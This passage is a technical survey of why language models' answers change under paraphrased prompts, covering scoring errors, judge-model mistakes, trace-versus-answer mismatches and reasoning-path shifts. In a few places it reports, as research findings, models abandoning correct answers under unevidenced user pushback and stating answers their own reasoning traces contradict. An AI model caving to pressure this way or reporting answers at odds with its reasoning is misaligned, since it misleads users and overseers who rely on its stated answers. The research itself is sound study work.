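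Taking the last option mentioned in the response as the answer is riskier. Suppose the egg problem offers A) 14, B) 18 and C) 20, and the model writes, "The answer is B. Option A counts the eggs she keeps, and option C comes from an adding mistake." This rule would record C. Kirouane and Petrocheilos's original scorer worked this way, even though their prompt asked for a separate line beginning "The answer is". It penalised models that went on to explain why the other options were wrong. On one test, it gave their fine-tuned model a false gain of 29.8 points, which was 18 times the standard error. The gain disappeared when they changed the scorer to look for the requested line first. They were comparing models rather than wordings, but a paraphrase that prompts a longer explanation could cause the same error. A significance test can't detect this problem, because a systematic error becomes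 more statistically significant as the sample grows.

In likelihood scoring, the software gives the model the question and options, reads the probability of each option at a fixed position, and records the most probable one, without using a written response. The position has to suit the prompt. *Inference for Reasoning Models* tested one model, recorded as Qwen3-14B, on 1,000 multiple-choice questions. Accuracy was 77.2% when the model wrote out an answer, but 21.1% when the software compared the probabilities of the option letters at the first position after a chat-style prompt. The gap was 12.6 points for Llama-3.1-8B and only 1.6 for Mistral-7B. If a reworded instruction leads the model to start with "I have chosen option B", the letter probabilities at the first position may not reflect its choice, because the first word is "I". An option's phrasing can also affect its probability, so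 *Are We Evaluating Knowledge or Phrasing?* (2026) scores each option by its best paraphrase.

A judge model usually compares the whole response with a reference answer, so it can handle a missing marker or an unexpected phrase. But it can also accept an answer in one phrasing and reject it in another, in which case the same answer would again be recorded as two different ones.

### Responses without an answer

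None of these methods can recover an answer that the model never wrote. When *Inference for Reasoning Models* ran Qwen3-8B with reasoning on and a limit of 256 tokens, the reasoning traces used all the tokens, leaving none for a response. Accuracy was still 8.4%, presumably because the software found some correct numbers in the unfinished traces. In *Beyond the greenwash* (2026), tight token limits made about 95% of the responses from two reasoning models unusable. Letting the models finish and then asking for their choice in a fixed format raised the usable share to 96–100%.

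A token limit can produce a flip if one wording leads to a longer trace, which is cut off before the model gives its answer. The flip then depends on both the model's behaviour and the limit the experimenter chose. Regrading can't repair these cases, so the experimenter has to raise the limit and run both wordings again.

Studies also differ in how they treat missing answers. *CAVEWOMAN* (2026) counts them as wrong, so a right answer on one wording and a missing answer on the other counts as a correct-to-wrong flip. *Do LLMs Overthink Basic Math Reasoning?* (2025) leaves them out of its accuracy calculations. Its manual check of 500 responses found that the parser had succeeded on 98.7%. The failures included responses that gave contradictory answers and others that repeated characters endlessly. Leaving these out avoids recording wrong answers the model never gave, but it can hide a model's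 failure to finish on one of the wordings. Recording "no answer" as a separate outcome avoids both problems.

### A changed format or a misread response

If a prompt asks for only a number and the model replies with a paragraph, the model has failed to follow the instruction. If this happens on only one wording, the model's behaviour has really changed, and the change could break a program that relies on the output. But if the prompt sets no format and the software rejects a correct answer because it is written as "eighteen dollars", the grading is at fault. A rejection is a grading error if a careful reader who knew the instructions would have accepted the response.

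*AusClinBench* (2026), a benchmark on Australian clinical policy, found errors in its own exact-match scoring. The scoring rejected "the entire limb" because the answer key had "entire_limb", and it rejected a range written with a different kind of dash. The developers then gave the models a list of options for nine questions affected by such errors, and the recorded reasoning failures on them fell from 107 to 16. The developers acknowledge that the list may have caused some of this drop by making the questions easier. Regrading the old responses would have avoided this uncertainty.

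In *Paraphrase-Induced Output-Mode Collapse*, Liu and Meng (2026) studied how rewording a prompt changes the form of the response. They took 150 queries of four types, wrote five variants of each, and ran all 900 prompts on five compact models at temperature zero. When the original prompt asked for a bare label or a single choice, some variants led the model to reply in conversational prose. About 22% of the responses to these variants contained the correct label, while about 78% fell outside the set of allowed answers. Task type predicted the problem better than model choice did.

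Liu and Meng searched the whole response for the label, so extra prose around a correct label would not have caused a failure. But a response could fail by giving the right answer in other words, so the 78% figure doesn't measure how often the models changed their answers. Someone would have to read the responses to find out how many failed this way.

In *Probing Instruction Execution Stability of Large Language Models under Semantic Paraphrase*, Maiti and Chowdhury (2026) separated the answer from its format. They asked eight instruction-tuned models to sort 4,000 news items into four categories and return the label in JSON, a structured format that other programs can read. They kept the news items the same but gave the instructions in a base version and three paraphrases. Each model ran every version three times at a temperature of 0.2. To compare labels, the software accepted any clearly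 identifiable label, even in broken JSON.

The table compares the base instructions with the first paraphrase, and also gives the results of repeating the base instructions.

| Model | Same label on both wordings | Valid JSON on both wordings | Same label in three repeats | Valid JSON in three repeats |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 94.1% | 31.1% | 97.7% | 98.4% |
| Llama-3-8B | 82.7% | 14.6% | 87.8% | 89.8% |
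| Mistral-7B | 91.8% | 95.2% | 95.2% | 96.7% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 20.4% | 18.0% | 34.0% | 34.7% |

Qwen2.5-7B nearly always chose the same category, but its JSON was usually invalid when the prompt was paraphrased. In one case, it labeled a story "Sports" under both wordings, but on the paraphrase it omitted the brackets around its list of three supporting phrases. A strict parser would reject the whole response and record a changed answer. Chance can't explain the invalid JSON, because the model produced valid JSON in all three repeats for 98.4% of items. Olmo-3-7B is an exception because its labels often failed to match even when the instructions were identical. Some of those mismatches may be missing labels rather than changed ones.

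The experiment limited each response to 150 tokens, which left no room for long reasoning traces. Kirouane and Petrocheilos studied a reasoning model, a Qwen3.6 model that they trained to reason in Greek. After this training, the model left out the requested answer line on 24% of questions, and its mathematics accuracy was 83.3%, compared with 92.9% for the original model. Among responses that included the line, the trained model scored 95.8% and the original 96.0%. Most of the apparent loss in mathematics was therefore probably a formatting problem, although the model may also have left out the line more often on harder questions. Further training with reinforcement learning reduced the share of missing lines to 2.5%.

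Stronger models still make formatting errors. *The IOL-AI Challenge* (2026) scores answers to linguistics problems by their position in the output, so a missing or shifted line can cause several correct answers to be marked wrong. Lightly cleaning the output raised GLM-5.2's score from 30.5 to 45.0 and Claude Opus's from 61.0 to 75.1.

Wording can also affect how often extraction succeeds. *CAVEWOMAN* compares language at different levels of compression. On one set of science questions, the extraction software found an answer in 49% of Gemma-4-E4B's responses at the lowest level of compression and in 88% at the next. Someone looking only at accuracy might conclude that compression had improved the model's reasoning.

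### Replacing pattern matching with a judge

Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Flaw or Artifact?*, make the strongest case that grading exaggerates sensitivity to prompts. They tested seven models without a reasoning mode, including Gemma-2-9B and GPT-4.1-mini, on six benchmarks, with 12 prompt templates for each. Three benchmarks were multiple-choice, and the others covered story comprehension, mathematics and short factual questions. The researchers compared conventional scoring with grades from a judge model, Gemini 2.0 Flash, on five benchmarks and used only the judge on the factual one.

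On ARC-Challenge, a set of multiple-choice science questions, Gemma-2-9B's accuracy under conventional scoring ranged from 0.25 to 0.90 across the templates, with a standard deviation of 0.28. With the judge, the standard deviation was 0.005. Hua and colleagues give the judge's range as 0.17, but that must be a mistake, because 12 scores with that standard deviation can't span more than about 0.025. The judge also made the ranking of the four open models much more stable, raising the average correlation between templates from 0.30 to 0.92.

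These figures reflect a change in how the researchers obtained the answers as well as how they graded them, because the conventional method for the multiple-choice benchmarks was likelihood scoring. They don't mean that software had misread thousands of good responses. The mathematics results are a better guide to extraction errors, and the judge made little difference to them. The average ranking correlation was 0.959 with the conventional parser, which simplified expressions and checked whether they were equivalent, and 0.965 with the judge.

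Correctness on individual questions could also change while the averages stayed steady. Human annotators graded one model's responses to 50 questions from each benchmark under all 12 templates. Correctness was the same on every template for 73% of the questions overall and 68% of those in mathematics. The other 27% overall received both right and wrong answers, even with human grading. Hua and colleagues take the 73% as evidence that templates matter little, but the 27% is more important for counting flips. Without repeat runs, it isn't clear how many of those changes came from the templates. The study also varied the instructions, the format of the options and, in mathematics, the worked examples, but not the wording of the questions themselves.

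### When the judge is wrong

A more stable score isn't necessarily more accurate. A lenient judge could hide a real flip by accepting a wrong answer to one wording. For instance, a judge given the reference answer 18 might accept a response that calculates 18 but then gives Janet's earnings as $9.

Judges can also be too strict. In *Beyond Case Law* (2026), a study of legal questions, the judge rejected 15% of the answers that human raters accepted, and accepted only 3% of the answers that the raters rejected. If errors were independent, a 15% rejection rate would cause about a quarter of pairs with two correct answers to be recorded as flips. The share would probably be lower, since a judge is likely to treat similar answers alike.

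Showing the judge a reference answer can cause other problems. In *Judging Against the Reference*, Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026) replaced correct references with wrong ones and told 13 judge models to grade by the reference provided. On science questions with randomly swapped references, GPT-4o's grading accuracy fell from 98.5% to 49.8%, mostly because it rejected responses that matched the new reference. Qwen3-30B fell from 98.6% to 49.3%, but its reasoning version fell only from 99.0% to 85.2%, and GPT-5 from 97.6% to 95.3%. In *LLM-as-a-judge validity is strongly task-dependent across physics assessment formats* (2026), models marked students' work against a deliberately false solution and made the opposite error, sometimes giving correct answers almost no marks because the answers differed from that solution.

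Most benchmark reference answers are correct, and the judges in Lee and colleagues' study were usually accurate with the original ones. But a rewording can accidentally change the correct answer, making the original reference wrong. If the model then answers the new question correctly, a judge that follows the reference will record a flip. The answer may be accepted if the judge relies on its own knowledge instead, but then the experimenter won't notice that the paraphrase was faulty.

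Human checks can show how serious these errors are. Hua and colleagues measured agreement between the judge and the majority of three annotators on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance. Agreement was 0.92 overall and 0.86 in mathematics, which is good evidence that the judge was not widely lenient. It was only 0.67 on story comprehension, but agreement among the annotators was barely higher, at 0.69. The annotators had seen the reference answers, so the check can't rule out errors in those answers.

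Using several judges helps less if they make the same mistakes. *When Answer Evaluation Misleads Confidence Selection* (2026) points out that averaging can't remove an error the judges share, such as rejecting a correct answer that is missing from the reference. A better approach combines a pattern that looks for the requested answer line, a parser that tests mathematical equivalence, and a model that copies out the stated answer without seeing the reference. People can then read every response on which these methods disagree, along with a random sample of the rest, without knowing which wording of the question each response came from.

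*LogicSkills* (2026) used a similar process to check a model that extracted answers. A second model flagged five possible errors, and a human reviewed these and ten unflagged cases. Only one was a clear extraction error, in which the response changed its answer partway through and the extractor missed the correction. The estimated accuracy was 98% to 99%, but the human reviewed so few unflagged cases that the check could easily have overlooked errors that both models missed.

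### Regrading 100 pairs

In a hypothetical experiment, a researcher runs a model on 100 pairs of paraphrased word problems, saves every response, and extracts the answers with a single pattern that captures a number after "answer is" or an equals sign. The software records 12 flips. The researcher then regrades all 200 responses with the combined methods and a human check, without running the model again.

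| What the saved responses show | Pairs | Flip at first | Flip after regrading |
|---|---|---|---|
| The stated answers differ | 6 | Yes | Yes |
| The stated answers match, but the software took a number from the working | 4 | Yes | No |
| The stated answers match, but the software rejected one because of its notation | 2 | Yes | No |
| The stated answers differ, but the software recorded the same number for both | 1 | No | Yes |
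| The stated answers match, and the software read both correctly | 87 | No | No |
| Total flips | | 12 | 7 |

The first pass misclassified seven pairs. Six of the 12 flips it recorded were false, and it missed one real flip, so the corrected total is 7. In the missed pair, one response said "9 × 2 = 18, so Janet earns $9 a day", and the pattern captured the 18 instead of the final answer, 9. Rechecking only the 12 recorded flips would have missed this case and given a total of 6.

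The responses are the same in both passes, so the drop from 12 to 7 can only come from the grading. The experimenter should still note whether each response followed the requested format, since rewording the question may cause the model to break the format even when its answer is unchanged.

The repeat baseline needs regrading too, because misread responses also create false flips between runs of identical text. Suppose regrading leaves 4 flips in 100 pairs of identical wordings. Subtracting those 4 from the 7 flips that remain between reworded pairs after regrading gives an excess disagreement of 3 in 100. Subtracting them from the original 12 would overstate the excess as 8, because the two figures come from different grading methods.

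## When the stated answer departs from the reasoning

The flips that remain after regrading are pairs in which the model stated two different answers. The next step is to compare each stated answer with the conclusion of its reasoning trace, to see whether a wrong answer arose when the model stated it or earlier.

### Sorting runs by trace and answer

Most runs fall into one of four groups, depending on whether the trace reaches the right conclusion and whether the response states the right answer. For the eggs, the groups look like this:

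| | Right answer stated | Wrong answer stated |
|---|---|---|
| Trace reaches the right conclusion | Trace 18, answer 18 | Trace 18, answer 9 (misstatement) |
| Trace reaches a wrong conclusion | Trace 20, answer 18 (late correction) | Trace 20, answer 20 |

Some traces end without a clear conclusion. An experimenter should record these separately, because guessing would push them into one of the four groups.

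To explain a flip, the experimenter has to compare the trace with the answer in both runs, including the one with the right answer. Suppose both traces end at 20, which is wrong, and the response to wording A corrects the mistake while the response to wording B repeats it. Run B alone looks like an ordinary reasoning error because its trace and answer agree. But both traces reached the same number and only the answers differ, so the flip arose in the answer step.

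### Correct traces under pressure from the user

Li, Krishnan and Padman (2026), in *The Chain Holds, the Answer Folds*, used these four groups to study what happens when a user disputes a correct answer. Their rates don't carry over to reworded questions, because they tested pushback rather than paraphrase. But their experiment shows how to look for errors in the answer step and how hard those errors are to confirm.

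Each conversation had nine rounds. The model answered a question in the first round, and in each of the other eight it received the same question again, preceded by a new objection. Some objections expressed doubt ("Are you sure?"), others appealed to experts or majority opinion, and two named a wrong answer. The order of the objections varied between questions, and the earlier rounds stayed in the conversation. None of the objections offered evidence, so the model had no good reason to change its answer.

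Li and colleagues took 700 questions each from MT-Consistency, which has four-option general-knowledge questions; MMLU-Pro, which has harder questions in 14 subjects, mostly with ten options; and GSM8K. They ran Qwen3-32B on all three sets. On the two multiple-choice sets, they also ran it with reasoning off and tested two other models: GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI that writes a separate reasoning trace, and Google's Gemma-4-31B. They turned off Gemma's reasoning mode and prompted it to reason step by step in its response.

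Qwen3-32B also judged the traces. It read each trace without seeing the question or the correct answer, and returned the option the trace concluded with, or "N" if there was no clear conclusion. Li and colleagues then looked at every question that a model first answered correctly and later answered wrongly. The table shows how often the trace still concluded with the correct option in the first round with a wrong answer.

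| Model | MT-Consistency | MMLU-Pro | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B, reasoning on | 50.7% of 67 flips | 50.0% of 40 | 32.0% of 25 |
| Qwen3-32B, reasoning off | 12.8% of 179 | 14.6% of 82 | not run |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 85.7% of 14 | 52.9% of 17 | not reported |
| Gemma-4-31B, reasoning in the response | 19.0% of 21 | 22.2% of 9 | not reported |

Li and colleagues report that, with reasoning on, about half of Qwen3-32B's first flips on the multiple-choice questions followed a correct trace, compared with 11–15% with reasoning off. One question asked where tonsillar tissue is commonly found, and the correct option was C. After a single "Are you sure?", the model worked through the options again in its trace and ended on C, but answered D. The share was 55.1% when Li and colleagues removed the options and asked for a short answer, so the mismatch doesn't depend on choosing a letter.

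Li and colleagues suggest that the share was lower on GSM8K (32%) because the last step of an arithmetic trace already produces the answer, so the model is less likely to state a different one. But that share is based on only 8 of 25 flips, with a 95% confidence interval of 17% to 52%, so the true rate could be the same as on the other sets. The counts for GPT-OSS and Gemma are even smaller, and they treat those results as supporting evidence only.

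### How far to trust the 50%

Li and colleagues conclude that reasoning in a separate trace causes the mismatch, but the comparison between modes supports this less strongly than the table suggests. On MT-Consistency, 30.1% of answers flipped with reasoning off and 12.0% with it on. If these rates and the shares in the table describe the same questions, flips after a correct conclusion rose from about 4% of questions with reasoning off to 6% with it on, while flips after a wrong or unclear conclusion fell from about 26% to 6%. The share of flips that followed a correct conclusion therefore rose mainly because reasoning prevented most of the other flips, and only partly because misstatements became more common.

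With reasoning off, there is also no separate trace to compare with the answer. The judge presumably read the working in the response itself, where the conclusion and the stated answer are often the same sentence, so a low mismatch rate would be almost inevitable. The same problem affects Gemma, whose rates were close to those of Qwen3 with reasoning off.

Li and colleagues also compared reasoning on and off at five Qwen3 sizes, from 1.7 to 32 billion parameters, using a fixed order of objections and a different judge. The share was higher with reasoning on at every size, by 14 to 67 points. For the 32-billion-parameter model, it was 69% here and about 50% in the main experiment. The share seems reliably higher with reasoning on, but how much higher depends heavily on the set-up.

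A more basic concern is that the judge saw at most 6,000 characters of each trace, roughly 1,000 words. Li and colleagues don't state which part of a longer trace they kept or how many traces exceeded the limit. A trace might support option C for its first 1,000 words, then switch to D in response to the user's objection. If the judge saw only the beginning, it would return C, and the run would count as a misstatement even though the reasoning itself had changed. This error could inflate the figures for long traces in particular.

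Their audit of the judge can't settle this, because the second judge, GPT-4o, was given the same shortened text. GPT-4o agreed with the first judge on 86 of 100 apparent misstatements, found no clear conclusion in 13, and picked a different option in one. It found a clear conclusion in all 100 runs where the trace and answer were both right. The two judges therefore interpreted the text similarly, but the traces behind the apparent misstatements were somewhat more ambiguous than those from the correct runs.

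### The answer slot and a failed repair

The model's own probabilities at the end of the trace are better evidence. Li and colleagues supplied the opening words of an answer straight after the trace, then measured how likely Qwen3-32B was to write each option letter in the next position, which they call the answer slot. In the misstatement group, the correct letter was the most likely one in 84% of runs, with an average probability of 0.82. They measured 12,600 runs in total, but the 84% comes from only 80 misstatements. The result was similar, at 86%, when they used opening words that the model had naturally written.

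This partly answers the worry about shortened traces. If the later part of a trace had moved to the wrong option, the model should usually favour that option at the end. It did in only about one in six misstatements, so most of these traces probably supported the right answer.

It is also puzzling that the model ranked the right option highest and then stated another. The reverse happens in late corrections, where the trace is wrong but the stated answer is right. In 197 such runs, the correct letter was the most likely one in the answer slot only 1.5% of the time. In both kinds of mismatch, the answer slot matches the trace and fails to predict the stated answer. The slot measures a forced answer, but in an ordinary run the model writes its own response, and the words before the answer can change the answer it gives.

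Li and colleagues suggest that when the user names a wrong option, it pulls the response away from the reasoning trace. The errors were concentrated in these cases, which fits this explanation, but the researchers didn't test the mechanism directly. A paraphrase doesn't normally suggest a wrong answer, so this cause wouldn't normally explain why an answer changes when a question is reworded.

Chance may also explain some of the misstatements. If the model samples its answer and gives the right option a probability of 0.82, it will choose another option 18% of the time. Li and colleagues selected these runs because the stated answer was wrong, so the group would include unlucky draws. Generating the response several times from the same finished trace would show how many of the misstatements recur.

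They also tried to repair the mismatches. Whenever the judge's reading of the trace disagreed with the stated answer, they had the model write a new response that matched the trace. On MT-Consistency, this corrected the answer in 13% of the repaired cases and harmed it in 56%, and overall accuracy fell by 2.6 points. On MMLU-Pro, it helped in 19% and harmed in 35%, and overall accuracy fell by 1.7 points. Accuracy on GSM8K barely changed.

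Li and colleagues attribute the failure to traces that discuss both the correct option and the user's wrong one, so that the new response can give either. The repair also seems to be triggered in the wrong cases. If "harmed" means that a right answer became wrong, most of the repairs on MT-Consistency replaced answers that were already right, so those answers can't have been misstatements. Some were probably late corrections, where the model recovered from a bad trace and the repair undid the correction. Taking the answer from the trace would fix the $9 in the egg example, but doing so for every mismatch can lose more right answers than it gains.

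### Rewording the request on a frozen trace

In Li and colleagues' experiment, the model wrote a new trace after each objection. *Stable Answers, Unfinished Reasoning* (Mo, Zhao and Geng, 2026) kept the trace fixed and changed only the request for an answer. This part of their work is close to a direct test of the answer step, although their main interest was whether software can safely cut reasoning short to save computing time.

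They saved 652 completed traces from Qwen3-8B and a 7-billion-parameter model trained on DeepSeek-R1's outputs. The problems came from MATH-500 and two American mathematics competitions. At regular intervals along each trace, they stopped the model and forced an answer of up to 32 tokens. They did this twice at each point, once with their own request for a boxed answer and once with the wording from CertaIndex, a published method for stopping traces early.

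Both requests used the same question and the same trace up to the stopping point, so any disagreement had to arise after that point, either in the few tokens that the model wrote or in extracting the answer from them. The comparison therefore isolates the answer step from the model's reading of the question and its earlier reasoning.

In the first tenth of a trace, the two requests produced different answers 54% of the time. The answers differed 16% of the time in the final third, and about 13% at the very end. Accuracy under the two wordings differed by only 0.9 percentage points across 46,360 pairs of forced answers. As with paraphrased questions, individual answers changed much more than average accuracy did.

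The high disagreement early on mostly reflects unfinished reasoning. When forced to answer, the model has to give something, even if its trace hasn't reached a conclusion. On one problem with the answer −24/25, the model gave 0 at 27 consecutive stops, covering nearly half the trace, but finished with the right answer. On another, which asked what fraction of 2 feet is 3 inches, it answered "D" at every stop for more than two thirds of the trace, although the problem wasn't multiple choice. Two annotators examined 134 cases in which repeated forced answers agreed on a wrong value, and judged that the model had settled on that value in only a quarter of the cases.

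Mo and colleagues don't report how often repeating the same request at the same place gives a different answer. Without that baseline, it isn't clear how much of the 54% or the 16% is due to the wording.

They also changed the request immediately before the answer, whereas a paraphrase changes the question, which comes before the whole trace. The question's wording can still affect the answer step because the question remains in the model's input. But text that far from the answer may have less influence, and there is some evidence that position matters.

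### Copying the last answer in the text

Garcia (2026), in *The Last Word Often Wins*, gave models a GSM8K problem with a worked solution and asked for the answer. The steps in the solution were correct, but the last line stated a wrong answer. For the egg problem, the solution might read, "16 − 3 − 4 = 9, and 9 × 2 = 18. The answer is 20." A model that follows the steps should answer 18, while one that copies the last line will answer 20.

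Larger models gave the wrong answer from the last line less often. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-7B gave it 98% of the time, Qwen3-8B 73%, and Qwen3-14B 48%. Qwen2.5-32B, which doesn't have a reasoning mode, gave it 1% of the time.

Garcia also varied whether the steps themselves were correct, using 150 problems for each combination. The table gives Qwen3-8B's accuracy.

| Steps in the solution | Right final line | Wrong final line |
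|---|---|---|
| Correct | 100% | 35.3% |
| Incorrect | 98.7% | 4.7% |

Errors in the steps made almost no difference when the final line was right, but when it was wrong, correct steps still led to the right answer about a third of the time. The position of the stated answer also mattered. Qwen2.5-7B copied a wrong answer in 59% of responses when it came at the end of the solution, but in 2% when it was in a heading before the question.

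A model that has just finished its own trace is in a similar position, since it writes its response after text that often ends with an explicit answer. Garcia's models read solutions supplied in the prompt, but one test suggests that it doesn't matter much whether the model wrote the solution itself. When Qwen2.5-3B received solutions it had written, with a wrong final line added, it copied the wrong answer 69% of the time, close to its 63% with the supplied solutions.

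If models treat their own traces in this way, the stated answer should usually match the last answer in the trace. But models don't always copy that answer. In the tonsil example, Qwen3-32B stated D even though its trace ended with an explicit choice of C.

Copying also makes it harder to tell a reasoning error from an error in the answer step. Suppose a trace correctly calculates 9 × 2 = 18 but ends with "so the answer is 9", and the response repeats the 9. A judge extracting the trace's conclusion would return 9 and classify both the trace and the response as wrong, although the model made its mistake only when it first stated the answer inside the trace. An experimenter can detect such cases by recording the result of the working and the trace's last explicit answer separately.

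### Similar reasoning with opposite answers

One way to compare two traces is to measure how similar they are. If the traces are nearly the same but the answers differ, the answer step might be responsible. In *Do Models Know Why They Changed Their Mind?*, Jeripity Venkata (2026) made this kind of comparison for factual questions in which a document contradicted what the model had learned in training.

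The experiment used eight model versions and presented each contradictory document with several different prompts. One prompt gave the model's earlier answer and then introduced the document as a source the user had found. Another instructed the model to rely on its own knowledge because the document might contain errors. For obscure facts, the same model gave opposite answers under these two prompts in 71 cases. The explanations in those pairs had an average similarity of 0.784, compared with 0.817 for pairs with the same answer and 0.140 for unrelated questions.

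These scores can miss the sentence that decides the answer. One question was about the occupation of Tsutomu Seki, a Japanese astronomer, and the document wrongly described him as a politician. Claude Sonnet 4.6 mentioned his comet discoveries and guitar teaching in both explanations, which had a similarity of 0.916. But one explanation said there might be another Tsutomu Seki who was a politician, while the other said the claim conflicted with the model's other information about him. Each answer followed from its explanation. In the egg problem, two traces could likewise share nearly every word and differ only in whether Janet sells the seven eggs or keeps them.

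Before comparing the texts, Jeripity Venkata also removed phrases such as "based on my knowledge" and "the document says". This stopped the wording of the instructions from determining the scores, but it may have removed some of the words that explained the choice.

A direct search for contradictions found that, of 2,263 responses that accepted the document's false claim, only one (0.04%) had reasoning that concluded the document was wrong. For the three versions with separate traces, the traces behind opposite answers were less alike (similarity 0.709) than the explanations in the responses (0.787). Most of that gap came from 13 pairs from Gemini 2.5 Flash. The sample is small, but the gap is a good reason to check the trace as well as the explanation in the response.

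### Wrong answers that appear at the final statement

In *Legibility is Not Interpretability*, Du, Hoyle and colleagues (2026) measured how much each step in a model's output changed the probability of its final answer. They restarted the model 50 times from each step and counted how many continuations reached the same answer as the original output. A step counted as consequential if it changed that probability by more than 10 percentage points, with at least 95% confidence. They used a judge model to sort the steps into types, such as calculation, self-checking and stating the final answer.

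In Qwen3-1.7B's wrong outputs on a mixture of competition problems and GSM8K, statements of the final answer were more often consequential than any other type of step, both with reasoning on and with it off. Du and colleagues suggest that, with reasoning off, the model often introduces a wrong answer at the end instead of reaching it through earlier steps.

But the probability of an answer can jump at the final statement even when that answer doesn't contradict the reasoning. Suppose that, after some muddled work on the eggs, 60% of continuations would end at 18 and 40% at 14. Once the model writes "the answer is 14", the probability of ending at 14 rises from 40% to nearly 100%. This answer doesn't contradict the reasoning, because the reasoning hadn't settled on one.

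The ranking also compares types of step without counting how many errors each type causes. An output might contain hundreds of calculations and only one or two statements of the answer, so calculations could still cause more errors overall. Looking at whole outputs, Du and colleagues found that the model with reasoning on approached its wrong answer gradually in 59% of cases and suddenly in 24%. With reasoning off, sudden changes were more common than gradual ones. Most wrong answers from reasoning models therefore seem to develop before the final statement.

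### Testing paraphrases at the answer step

None of these five groups of experiments reworded a question and tested whether the answer step alone produced a flip. An experimenter could test this with saved runs. For each flip that remains after regrading, people would read both complete traces and record the conclusion each trace reaches, without knowing which wording it came from. The model would then write ten new responses from the end of each saved trace.

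If the trace for wording B ends at 18 and all ten new responses give $18, the original $9 was probably a random error. If most give $9, something in the wording or the trace is causing the misstatement. Swapping the traces between the two wordings could show which.

Existing figures allow a rough estimate of what such a test might show. Misstatements occurred in under 1% of Phan and colleagues' ordinary runs. If they were as rare on every wording, they would affect at most about 2% of pairs. That would be up to a quarter of the 8% disagreement in correctness that Faghih and colleagues estimated for Qwen3-8B on GSM8K. The estimate is rough because the two studies used different tests.

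If misstatements were equally common on every wording, the repeat baseline would already include the disagreement they cause. The answer step could explain much of the excess disagreement only if some wordings caused misstatements much more often than others.

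## How rewording changes the course of the reasoning

If a trace ends on a wrong number, the error occurred before the answer step. The model may have misread the question, but it can also understand both wordings and still reach different answers, because the wording influences how it approaches the problem.

### An early choice of method

Wording A of the egg problem gives the price last, while wording B mentions "$2 apiece" before the eggs that Janet keeps. The sale is the same, but the earlier price might make the model more likely to start its trace with a multiplication. It has two valid methods to choose from:

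- Eggs first: 16 − 3 − 4 = 9, and 9 × 2 = 18.
- Money first: 16 × 2 = 32, 3 × 2 = 6 and 4 × 2 = 8, and 32 − 6 − 8 = 18.

The money-first method takes more steps and invites a particular slip, which is to subtract 7 eggs from 32 dollars and get 25.

The choice of method can depend on one token near the start of the trace. Once the model has written "16 × 2 = 32", it will most likely continue in dollars. A shift in the probability of one early token can therefore change the rest of the trace.

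Suppose the model starts with the eggs in 90% of runs on wording A but only 40% on wording B. Whatever the wording, it gets the right answer 98% of the time with the eggs-first method and 80% with the money-first method. Its accuracy is then

Wording A: 0.9 × 0.98 + 0.1 × 0.80 = 0.962

Wording B: 0.4 × 0.98 + 0.6 × 0.80 = 0.872.

The gap of 9 points is the product of two differences, (0.9 − 0.4) × (0.98 − 0.80). Rewording therefore would not change accuracy in this example if it did not affect the choice of method, or if both methods were equally reliable. If the model caught half of its slips by checking its work, the success rates would rise to 99% and 90%, and the gap would shrink to 4.5 points.

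If one token decides the method, then with greedy decoding the model would always start with the eggs on wording A and with the money on wording B. The answers would then differ only if one of those two traces contained a mistake.

Most changes of method would not change the answer. With sampling, 58% of pairs in this example would use different methods, and about 45% of all pairs would use different methods but still get both answers right.

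Sun, Mei and colleagues (2026), in *Same Answer, Different Reasons*, found that a model's reasoning can differ between languages even when its answers are correct. They gave six models problems from three benchmarks in seven languages, and compared the written steps between languages only where both answers were correct. On a scale where 0 is the level for unrelated sentences and 1 is the level for a translation, the content of the steps scored between 0.50 and 0.63 on average. On a scale where 1 means the same order and −1 means the reverse, the order of the steps scored between 0.31 and 0.47. Comparing each response as a single block of text hid much of the difference, giving much higher scores of 0.77 to 0.86.

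Translating a question changes the reasoning more than paraphrasing it does. Sun and colleagues found that the traces for an English question and its English paraphrase agreed more closely than the traces for the English question and its translations. But a model can produce different traces even from identical text, so before attributing a change of method to rewording, an experimenter needs to run the same wording repeatedly and measure how often the method changes, as well as the answer.

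### When several answers are correct

The egg problem has one right answer whichever method the model uses. But suppose Janet asks for one way to pack her 9 eggs into full boxes of 2 or 3. She could use three boxes of 3, or three boxes of 2 and one box of 3. A model that tries the larger boxes first will find the first solution, while one that starts with as many small boxes as possible will find the second. Listing the box sizes in the opposite order could therefore lead the model to a different correct answer.

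In *Many Solutions, One Answer*, Hou and Tang (2026) measured this effect using puzzles with two, four or six valid solutions. Each puzzle required matching five entities to five values under a list of exclusions, and the prompt stated that any valid solution was acceptable. They sampled 32 responses to each puzzle from several models, including Qwen3-1.7B with reasoning on and gpt-oss-20b. On the six-solution puzzles, a model's most common solution made up 58% to 72% of its valid answers. It would have made up about 26% if the models had chosen evenly.

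The models often behaved as if they filled the most constrained position first, tried the values in the order listed, and reported the first complete solution they found. On new puzzles where this rule and a search in name order led to different solutions, the rule matched 42% to 48% of the responses from the three main models, compared with 11% to 16% for name order. The rule is therefore a useful but incomplete description of the answers, and Hou and Tang do not claim that the models search this way internally.

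When the prompt listed the values in reverse order, the share of responses giving the solution that the new order favoured rose by 38 to 42 percentage points. Reversing the order of the exclusions for each entity had a much smaller effect, between 4 and 7 points. On logic puzzles written in ordinary language, reversing the values shifted the answers by 33 to 41 points.

The models could still find the other solutions. When extra facts left only one solution, they gave it 95% to 100% of the time on average, even if they had rarely chosen it before. Presenting the puzzle in random orders with random labels also made the answers more varied. On the six-solution puzzles, it spread Qwen3-1.7B's valid answers over the equivalent of 4.6 solutions instead of 2.5, while the share of valid answers fell only from 98.4% to 97.0%.

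Both answers satisfy every constraint, so switching from one to the other isn't an error. But a benchmark with a single reference answer would record the switch as a change from correct to wrong. For such problems, the scoring software should check each answer against the constraints.

### Finding where the answer settles

Forced answers at successive points can show when a trace settles on its answer. For the eggs, the results might look like this:

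| Last sentence of the trace so far | Forced answer | Model's confidence |
|---|---|---|
| (no trace) | 32 | 35% |
| Janet starts with 16 eggs. | 32 | 40% |
| She eats 3 and bakes 4, which makes 7. | 14 | 55% |
| That leaves 16 − 7 = 9 to sell. | 18 | 93% |
| At $2 each, 9 eggs bring in $18. | 18 | 99% |
| Check: 9 + 7 = 16, so that's right. | 18 | 99% |

The commitment point is the place in the trace after which the forced answer no longer changes. Here it comes after the third sentence, before the model has written 18. The 32 and the 14 are temporary answers, and the final check doesn't change the answer. If the trace for wording B stayed at 14 from its second sentence onward, the experimenter would know where to start looking for the cause of the flip.

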